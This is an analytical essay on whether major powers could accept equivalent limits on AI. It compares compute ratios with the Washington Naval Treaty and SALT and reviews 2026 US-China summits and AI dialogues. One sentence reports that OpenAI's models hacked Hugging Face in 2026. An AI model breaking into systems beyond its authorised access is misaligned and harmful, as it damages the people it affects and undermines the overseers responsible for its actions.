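# Equivalent limits on AI among the major powers, and the strategic-autonomy objections to them

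## The question, the powers and the kinds of limit

A limit on artificial intelligence is a rule that stops a state, or the companies under its law, from building, using or transferring some kind of AI. Any government can impose one on itself, but keeping it is harder because a state that slows its own developers risks falling behind a rival that does not. For that reason, Barnett (2026) concluded in *The Closing Window* that lasting restraint of almost any sort needs assurance that rivals are holding back too. The question is whether the United States, China and the other major powers could accept limits that bind each to a comparable degree, and what stops them.

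Part of the answer is that governments fear keeping the rule and finding out too late that a rival did not. They also want to keep decisions about their defence and economy in their own hands, a wish usually called strategic autonomy. And they distrust each other's motives. China's developers publish almost all their models for anyone to download. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) expect that Beijing would see American pressure against this practice as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese industry, whatever safety reasons Washington gave.

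### The major powers

The major powers are those whose refusal could defeat a limit: the United States and China first, then Russia, India, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union as a bloc. Russia, India, France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons and armed forces that could field AI regardless of what the others agreed. The European Union writes the rules for one of the world's largest markets, and one of its members, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, which supplies machines that the makers of the most advanced chips depend on.

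The United States and China matter most because they have most of the compute. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation those chips perform. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

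A bargain between Washington and Beijing would therefore cover most of the hardware, but it would not be enough. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a state that stays outside an agreement, starts far behind, and then buys enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. Because the signatories stay at that limit, the outsider has a fixed target. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

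### How far apart the United States and China are

The gap between American and Chinese AI models is usually measured by how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American one. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months. The figure comes from Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests of ability into one score. Since 2023, American developers have made every model at the top of that index, and Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to catch up, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

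An average that reaches back to 2023 is a poor guide to the current gap, but government testers have measured it more recently. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did better. CAISI (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking skill similar to that of an American model only four months old. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking and finds that the two Chinese models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the downloadable models of early and mid-2025.

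Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile". However, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the latest frontier systems at hacking. By late November, there was talk of the gap widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months and cited export controls among the causes.

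The evidence suggests a lag of about six to nine months, and less in some skills. The lag behind the best American systems may well be longer, because CAISI's estimate of eight months compares publicly available models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, that it declined to release publicly because of its ability to find security flaws in software.

News reports also give a quite different figure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and The Next Web (2026) concluded from Stanford University's annual AI report that China had nearly closed it. The figures in months and in percent can both be right. If the leader scores 90 on some test and the follower 87, the follower is about 3 percent behind, but the leader may still have passed 87 half a year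 earlier. Measuring the gap in months has its own weakness, because models improve more in a month when progress is quick. Epoch AI calculated that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so a lag of seven months now spans almost twice as much ability as it once did. A negotiator who starts from 3 percent will see two near-equals, and will want different terms from one who starts from eight months and sees a leader and a follower.

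The United States clearly leads China in compute. In an estimate published in November 2026, Epoch AI put the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The directory entry *Huawei Horinger* gives the site the power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit, which implies well over a million for Colossus 2. Huawei will not soon close the gap with its own chips. It will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

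But China's total is uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese customers also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit and Epoch AI leaves out of that estimate.

A country with roughly a seventh of America's compute can stay within a year of it largely because methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Over seven months, that is a factor of about 2 to 11, so a developer that reaches the same level seven months late needs far less compute if it has learned the newer methods. How Chinese companies learn these methods is disputed. US federal agencies have accused six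 of them of training their models on American ones, but analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think this is only part of the explanation.

### Three kinds of limit

The limits under discussion restrict military use, development or transfer.

A limit on military use restricts what armed forces do with AI, but not the technology itself. The standard example is a rule that a human must decide on an attack. Software may sort through images or propose targets, but a person has to give the order. The presidents of the United States and China endorsed a similar principle in 2024, when both affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its policy depend on the other's. Each thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons and said so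 at a meeting.

Limits on development apply earlier, while a system is being made. The leading proposal is a ceiling on training compute. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and larger calculations have tended to produce more capable models. In Barnett's version, governments ban any training run above a stated amount of calculation. They gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track new chips from the factory so that none go elsewhere, and fit the hardware with ways to detect forbidden training. They also restrict research that would let developers do more with less compute, and each state opens its arrangements to checks by the others. People could still use existing models. Finke's version lets the parties raise the ceiling in steps as they come to think it safe. Finke also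 notes that AI would keep improving under a ceiling alone, because better data and methods would let developers train better models within it.

A limit on transfer stops goods or know-how from crossing a border. It can apply to chips, as American export controls do, or to finished models and their weights. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It soon lifted the controls on Fable 5, but as of mid-July it still allowed only approved American users to use the more capable Mythos 5. Transfer limits are the kind most in force today and the least mutual. They differ from the other kinds because a government can impose them on its own companies without asking its rival for anything, and usually does so to hold that rival back.

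### Arms control, and why AI fits it badly

Rivals have limited dangerous technology together before, through arms control. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the classic account by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, uses the term for "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve the shared aims of making war less likely, making it less destructive if it comes, and cutting the cost of preparing for it. The parties need not trust or like each other, as long as they see some outcome that both would rather avoid. The definition includes treaties, informal understandings, and steps that one side takes in the hope that the other will respond.

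People who argue about AI often use the term more narrowly, to mean a negotiated trade of one restriction for another, and they disagree about whether to seek such trades. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the AI talks that the United States and China agreed to hold in 2026 to aim at agreements that would put "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, reject such trades. They want experts from both sides to compare methods of testing and safeguarding models, without either side asking for or making concessions, and would put off discussing red lines until some trust has returned. Their approach is easier to start, but it can produce only the restraint that each government already favours for itself. It is unlikely to produce a ceiling on training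 compute, which would require large sacrifices from both sides.

The trade is also harder to agree on for AI than it was for missiles, which have hardly any use outside war. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system serves civilian and military ends. For example, Claude Mythos's ability to find software flaws lets a company repair its software but would also let an intruder break into it, so banning that ability would remove the defensive use too. Anthropic gave access to a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could strengthen their defences, but the group included no Chinese institutions.

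Private companies build the leading AI models and depend on selling them, whereas governments order missiles and keep them in their own arsenals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. A government that signed a limit would have to enforce it on firms with a great deal of money at stake. Finke expects such firms to work hard to meet the formal conditions for lifting a limit, whether or not the danger that prompted it had passed.

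Software is also easy to copy. Building a second missile takes a factory, but the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett concludes that a limit must take effect before training. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy has been deleted, even if it has. If the model is published, users can remove its safeguards and, as AISI warns, the developer can never withdraw it.

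The last difficulty is the speed of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. Methods are improving at the same time. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold gain each year, a developer could reach the forbidden level of ability with a ninth of the compute two years after governments set a ceiling. The parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling or restrict research itself, and Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would require some restriction on research.

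In one respect, AI is easier to control than this list suggests. Software may be easy to hide, but the hardware for training AI is large and, so far, scarce. A few factories make virtually all the advanced chips, and relatively few big data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated the size of the Horinger site partly from satellite images and the cooling equipment visible in them. The serious proposals for limits on development therefore start from chips. Their weak points are unrecorded chips, both smuggled ones and those in military data centres that no state is eager to open to a rival's inspectors.

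## What would make limits equivalent

Governments that agreed to limit AI chips would still have to settle how many each of them could keep. Limits are equivalent when they bind each party to a comparable degree, but two negotiators can both ask for equal treatment and mean incompatible things by it. There are four measures they might use:

- The same rule for all. One text applies to everyone, for instance a ban on training runs above a stated size, wherever each party started.
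- The same proportional cut. Every party gives up the same share of what it has, so the order of strength stays as it was.
- The same resulting capability. Once the limits are in force, each party can do what the others can. The strongest has to come down furthest, or the weakest may come up.
- The same effect on security. The limits leave each party as safe from the others as they are from it. Parties that face different dangers may then need different rules and different amounts.

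All four measures produce the same result when two powers start out equal and face the same dangers, but their results differ once one power is ahead.

### A worked example

Suppose power A has 100 units of compute and power B has 20. (The real gap between the United States and China is wider, around seven to one.) The table shows what A and B would each have under four possible agreements. The 5:3 ratio appears twice because the same ratio can hold at different amounts of compute.

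| Agreement | A has | B has | A to B | Total (now 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1:1 | 40 |
| Both halve | 50 | 10 | 5:1 | 60 |
| Ratio of 5:3, A stays at 100 | 100 | up to 60 | 5:3 | up to 160 |
| Ratio of 5:3, B stays at 20 | 33 | 20 | 5:3 | 53 |
| Ban on systems above one capability level | 100 | 20 | 5:1 | 120 |

Under the common ceiling, A gives up 80 units, while B gives up only the right to grow. B can defend this as the plainest form of equality, since the same number applies to both, but A will call it one-sided disarmament. The level of the ceiling matters as much as the principle. A ceiling of 150 would restrain neither side for now, while a ceiling of 60 would take 40 units from A and let B triple its stock.

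Halving suits A better. A can point out that it gives up 50 units while B gives up 10, but A still ends up with five times as much compute as B. Halving can also hurt B more because some uses of compute have a minimum size. If a useful project takes 15 units, both could carry it out before the cut, but only A can afterwards.

The 5:3 ratio is much more favorable to B than the present 5:1. If A stays at 100 units, B may add 40, but that permission is of little use unless someone will sell B the chips. A government that controls the chip supply could therefore agree to such a ratio and give up little. If B stays at 20 instead, A has to scrap two thirds of its compute.

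The capability ban lets both sides keep their chips. Suppose it takes 40 units to train a system at the forbidden level. At first the ban restrains only A, since B could not train such a system anyway. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, about 13 units would be enough a year later, and the ban would restrain B as well. The two sides' best systems would then be about equal, though A could still run five times as many copies. A might accept this ban more readily than a common ceiling because it would keep its chips, which would give it a head start if the agreement collapsed.

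So B would probably choose the common ceiling, and A would choose between halving and the capability ban. A government that mainly fears its rival will look at the ratio, but one that mainly fears AI itself will look at the totals in the last column, where one version of the 5:3 ratio lets the world's compute grow by a third. None of the agreements guarantees the same effect on security, because that depends on facts about the two powers that a chip count leaves out. Naval negotiators argued about such facts a century ago before choosing the 5:3 ratio.

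### The Washington Naval Treaty

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the main naval powers stop building capital ships, the largest warships, and scrap many of those they had. Britain and the United States would have equal fleets and Japan would have one 60% as large, a ratio usually written 5:5:3. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922, text in "The World and Japan" Database) capped capital-ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers followed the same 5:5:3 ratio. No country could have a capital ship above 35,000 tons or one with guns above 16 inches. The treaty thus combined two meanings of equivalence, since countries had the same limits on each ship but different limits on their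 fleets.

The powers also disagreed about the starting point. The Japanese delegation argued that counting the fleets already at sea put Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Britain could have claimed a larger fleet than America's on that basis, but it accepted parity because it expected to come third in an unrestricted race. Negotiators over compute would face a similar dispute about whether to count chips on order and half-built data centres.

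Japan's navy believed it could win a war against the United States with a fleet 70% the size of the American one, but not with 60%. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% larger than the defending fleet. If Japan had 60 ships to America's 100, the American fleet would be 67% larger, which was enough to attack, but if Japan had 70, it would be only 43% larger. American planners had reached much the same conclusion. Asada's *From Washington to London* quotes Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji explaining that this was why the United States insisted on 60% and Japan on 70%.

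Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, had two further objections. The first was that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity, so 70% was already a concession and 60% made the agreement an "unequal treaty". The second was that the United States could quickly turn its huge industry to making weapons and so needed few in peacetime, whereas Japan had to have its ships ready when war began. Fleets that were equal in peacetime would not have stayed equal for long in a war. By the same reasoning, a country that makes few AI chips may want a larger stock than its rival's to feel as safe, because it could not replace or expand that stock quickly.

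His superior, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, overruled him. He thought that Japan could not afford the race and that avoiding war with America was central to national defence. In return, he obtained Article XIX of the treaty, which froze fortifications and naval bases on most of the three powers' Pacific islands, including the American ones in Guam and the Philippines. Without improved bases nearby, the larger American fleet would be weaker when it reached the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance there, despite the lower ratio. Hughes gave up little, since he believed that Congress would not pay for major bases on those islands anyway.

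A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered smaller warships and tried to satisfy both sides by adjusting when ships would be built. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted little more than 60% of America's strength in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed not to finish the last of its own until 1938. Japan would therefore have 72.2% of America's strength in 1935, and a declining percentage after that.

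The Japanese government abandoned the ratio four years later. Its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, said in a speech in November 1934 that the ratio involved a "question of prestige", as Papers Past's *No Ratios* reported. In December he gave notice that Japan was ending the treaty. His note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, described ending the ratio system as basic policy. Japan wanted a common upper limit for all three navies, and hoped to set it low enough that Japan too would have to make substantial cuts.

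In the American reply to the notice, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) supported "absolute equality" in national security but not equality of armaments. The American delegate Norman Davis developed the argument in London in January 1936. He wrote in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that equal security could only mean that each country was superior in its own waters, which depended on distance, coastlines, fortifications and scattered possessions as well as ships. With an equal fleet, a country already protected by geography would have far more than it needed for defence. Saito had already answered this argument in his speech, saying it assumed that the Americans might come west to fight but that the Japanese would never go east.

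In a letter included in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)*, President Roosevelt instead suggested cutting each country's total tonnage by a fifth. Applied to capital ships, that would have left the United States with 420,000 tons and Japan with 252,000, still 60% of the American total. Japan wanted to replace the 5-5-3 ratio with 3-3-3 or 5-5-5, according to an American statement to the Senate reproduced by ibiblio. Roosevelt had already ruled out any treaty that called for larger navies, which excluded 5-5-5, and 3-3-3 would have required the United States and Britain to scrap two fifths of their ships. The Japanese delegation walked out, and the Washington treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

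Both governments had reasoned from geography and reached opposite conclusions. In 1921 a press statement attributed to Katō Tomosaburō claimed slightly more than 60% for Japan because of its position, and in 1936 Davis cited position as a reason to keep Japan where it was. But both were arguing about the same fairly definite quantity, the advantage a fleet has when it fights near home. Negotiators over AI have no such quantity to start from, because distance doesn't weaken an attack through software.

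### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles. In this Interim Agreement, whose text is in San Diego State University's *1972 SALT I* (1972), both governments promised in identical words not to start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Because the two countries already had different numbers of these launchers, the same promise produced different ceilings.

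The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists limits of 1,054 land-based missile silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The submarine limits were 710 American launch tubes and 950 Soviet ones, but either side could reach its limit only by dismantling older launchers one for one. Adding the silos to the tubes each side had at the start gives 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, or 38% more.

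The terms were less lopsided than those totals suggest. According to an official account that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) republished, the United States had no silos under construction, so the freeze did not stop any. The ceiling on launchers was also a poor measure of what either side could destroy, because the agreement did not count long-range bombers, of which the United States had far more, or restrict the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already deployed missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and the Soviet Union had not yet done so.

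Senator Henry Jackson still objected to the visible numbers. In September 1972, his amendment to Congress's resolution approving the agreement urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Hull and Davis had told Japan in the 1930s that equal armaments were the wrong test, but Congress asked for them in 1972, when the United States had the lower ceiling.

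President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The totals were equal partly because they were high, close to what both powers already had, and partly because they did not count American aircraft based in Europe or stop the Soviet Union from keeping larger missiles that could carry more. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), written by the negotiators, had 20 articles and a protocol on verifying multiple warheads. Separate articles covered definitions, the overall total and additional limits on land-based missiles. Brezhnev and Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in 1979, but the U.S. Senate never approved it.

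### When the parties differ in kind

Equivalent limits are harder to write for AI than for American and Soviet missiles, which were at least the same sort of thing. The United States and China develop AI in different ways, so a rule written in general terms can restrict almost only one of them. A cap on how much compute a private company may own would mainly affect a handful of American firms, which own most of the world's compute. A ban on state funding or direction of advanced models would probably restrict China more, because its government plays a larger part in steering the industry. To treat the two countries alike, negotiators would have to limit an activity, such as a training run of a given size, regardless of who carries it out. The limit would then also cover armed forces and intelligence agencies, where both governments would be most reluctant to admit that it applies.

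The same problem arises with published models. If an agreement banned releasing the weights of powerful models, the leading American developers would lose little because they already keep theirs private, but China's developers would have to give up the way they reach users at home and abroad. Washington would lose something too, since MacCarthy and Schonander point out that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 credits open models with "geostrategic value". A rule could just as easily tilt the other way, for example by requiring developers to let the other side's institutions use their strongest models for defence against hackers. The American side would have to give up the most under this rule, since Anthropic has refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

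Governments could try to balance a concession on open models against a concession on something else, such as chips, as Katō Tomosaburō balanced ships against bases. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States should not even contemplate that particular trade. Governments willing to make it would still have no agreed exchange rate, because no one can say how many chips the freedom to publish a model is worth.

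The difference between leader and follower is the hardest to remove from a rule. Even a neutral-sounding rule such as "no party may go beyond today's level" affects them differently. If it refers to each party's own level, a leader with 100 units and a follower with 20 stay at those levels for as long as the agreement lasts. Both have made the same promise, as in SALT I, but the follower has promised to stay behind. The leader can argue that it is giving up more growth because it had planned to build more, which may be true, but the follower is still behind. If "today's level" means the highest level any party has reached, the leader has to stop immediately, while the follower can keep building until it catches up.

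A freeze on chips would preserve some advantages more than others. While the freeze lasted, A could run five times as many copies of a system as B. A's lead in the quality of its best system might shrink, because methods would keep improving and B could learn them. Barnett's proposal to restrict research is intended for safety, but it would slow that improvement and so preserve A's lead in quality for longer.

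A common ceiling on training is the most developed proposal for a single rule that binds everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose forbidding any training run above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so neither developer could train its model again under the ceiling. China could easily carry out the largest permitted run, since Huawei's Horinger site could complete it in less than half a day if its chips worked at 40% of their peak speed. Extra chips would no longer help the United States train a larger model, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among the plan's drawbacks.

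But that loss would not be immediate. The plan lets people keep using existing models that are safe, including ones that took more training than the ceiling allows. If an American model had been trained with 100 times the permitted amount, a Chinese developer could match it under the ceiling only once methods had become 100 times more efficient. That would take a little over one year at the fastest rate Barnett cites and a little over four at the slowest, and longer if the restrictions on research worked. Until then, the common ceiling would act like a freeze in the leader's favour, and Beijing would have reason to ask for access to the older models or for their withdrawal.

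### Whether exact equivalence is needed

There is a good case that negotiators should not look for exact equivalence. A government deciding whether to sign can ask whether it would be better off with the agreement than without it, rather than whether its rival got the same terms. Suppose that without an agreement, A would grow to 300 units and B to 40, leaving B 260 units behind. If both instead halve their present stocks, to 50 and 10 units, B is 40 units behind. The treaty is then an improvement for B even though it leaves B with a fifth of A's compute. A may gain as well, by avoiding the expense or the danger of the race.

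States have often signed treaties on that reasoning. Asada recounts that as early as 1919 Katō Tomosaburō told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. A ratio of 60% was a better prospect for Japan than the likely result of an arms race. Britain gave up a larger fleet for a guarantee of parity, and the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union because the agreement stopped a Soviet build-up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more unequal than any of these, since it allows five states nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members.

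For AI, the argument depends on what Beijing expects to happen without an agreement. Even a poor ratio may be worth accepting now if it expects export controls to keep shrinking its share of the world's compute, but it has less reason to accept one if it expects better methods to keep its developers within months of the frontier. How much the parties fear AI itself also matters. Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and that a stronger belief in large-scale AI risk would likewise make them less protective of their sovereignty. By the same logic, they would argue less over ratios.

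The weakness of this case is that unequal terms last only as long as the weaker party tolerates them, and the people who decide that may not be the ones who signed. Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, a few months after the general staffs adopted a defence policy that treated war with America as inevitable. Katō Kanji's faction spent the following years driving the treaty's supporters out of influential posts, and an attacker shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi after he forced through the London treaty of 1930. Oh (2025) attributes Japan's restraint to an elite consensus that the country could reduce its armaments and still gain status, and finds that this restraint lasted until the consensus collapsed and the depression disappointed the public's expectations. The naval balance had not changed. By 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, years of bargaining had turned fleets into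 measures of status as well as safety, so concessions on bases or timing could not make up for a lower number.

SALT I met the same kind of resistance much sooner, and in the stronger country. Jackson's amendment came within four months of the signing, although the United States was ahead in bombers and warheads. An agreement that is fair in its effects can still fail if a legislature thinks its headline figures are unfair. Negotiators might therefore do better to set one common ceiling and compensate for differences between countries through timetables or the choice of what to count.

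Equivalence also depends on how long the limits need to last. The Washington treaty ran for 12 years before Japan gave notice, and for two more after that. Scher and colleagues think the world might have to hold back superintelligence for decades. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement.

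## What counts as convergence, and how much of it exists

Convergence means several states moving towards the same limits, whatever the cause. It does not require a treaty. The naval and missile treaties set numerical limits, but the United States and China have signed nothing like that on AI. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, and much of the case that the two countries are converging rests on what their governments said about those meetings.

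### Words, law and conduct

States can converge in what they say, in the rules that bind them, or in what they do. One possible rule is that a person must approve every air strike. Two states converge in words when both governments endorse this rule. They converge in law when each writes it into binding military orders or both ratify a treaty that contains it. They converge in conduct when neither side's drones strike without approval, even if the radio link has failed and the target is about to get away.

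Any of these can happen without the others. An army may follow the rule without announcing it, only because its drones are too unreliable to operate unsupervised. A government may announce the rule and then exempt the units that find it inconvenient. Rivals are safer only if conduct changes, but conduct is the hardest thing for outsiders to see, so they tend to judge by public statements.

Two states holding the same position is also not enough to count as convergence on limits. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. If he was right about China, the two governments shared a position, but it was to add no limits.

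How states arrive at a shared limit affects how long it lasts. In a bargain, each side gives something up in return for the other's restraint, so a breach by one releases the other. A government can also copy a rule that seems to work elsewhere, without any negotiation. A state under pressure accepts a limit for fear of losing something, such as its supply of chips, and may drop the limit once it finds another supplier. States can also decide separately on rules that happen to match. These rules can survive a rival's cheating as long as each state's own reasons hold, but either state can abandon its rule without having to explain itself to the other.

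Separate decisions can also converge in ways that have little to do with limits on AI. By May, the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, to around ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. Later that month Nvidia had still delivered none, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made the Chinese side worry about tampering. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington withholds its best chips to keep China behind, and China is wary of the lesser ones because it doesn't want to depend on American supplies.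 Both policies reduce the number of American chips in China without restricting what Chinese developers may build.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents reached their understanding on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima understanding, but MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. Both accounts may be right, because the presidents needed little technical work to endorse a principle that each government already held. No second round followed after Trump returned to office in 2025.

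The Lima understanding is the clearest case of convergence in words. Both governments endorsed it, and it concerns a single decision that very few people are allowed to make. But it leaves much open. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. If he is right, a president could make the decision personally but rely on a warning put together by software. In May 2026, Sun suggested that the two governments add detailed rules for assessing and controlling such risks and bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

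Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The announcement gave no agenda, but Bessent had already said that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

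Fudan University points out that this framing shifted the talks from direct military competition between the two states to a threat they share. That made the framing easier to accept, though a serious attempt to stop powerful models from spreading would mainly burden China's developers, because they publish their models.

Each side also attributed the other's interest in talks to weakness. Bessent said China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked to put AI on the summit agenda because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. Governments with these beliefs can easily agree to meet, but each will expect the other to make the concessions.

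Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week, and said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

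The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet with two AI commitments, which Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet by November, and a "communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing confirmed a dialogue and an incident channel the next day. It also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

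The case for an incident channel is that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack, a danger that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raised in May. But Berkowitz observes that the governments have not made clear which incidents would count or what they would have to tell each other. Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If the models had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, American officials would have had to decide whether to report it and how much to reveal about them. The channel doesn't stop either country from building or using anything, so it isn't a limit, though it could help keep a limit in place after an accident.

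Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

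Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen on the same day for a three-power declaration, which would have been an opportunity to extend the Lima understanding to Russia, as Sun had suggested. The three leaders said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists three other points of agreement, none of them on AI: reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the reach of international courts. Putin said that the declaration would not force any country to comply.

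Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The issues already pending for that meeting are tariffs and the trade truce.

### The readouts side by side

After a summit, each government publishes its own summary, or readout. Comparing the readouts is a simple test of convergence in words, although the accounts are not all equally official. China's come from its foreign ministry and state news agency. The American account for September is an official fact sheet, but those for May and November come largely from interviews.

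| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May: aim of the talks | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Promote AI's development and improve its governance |
| Washington, September: name of the technology | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Washington, September: dialogue | On risks and benefits, to meet by November | On risks and benefits, to meet in November |
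| Washington, September: incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A mechanism for AI-related incidents |
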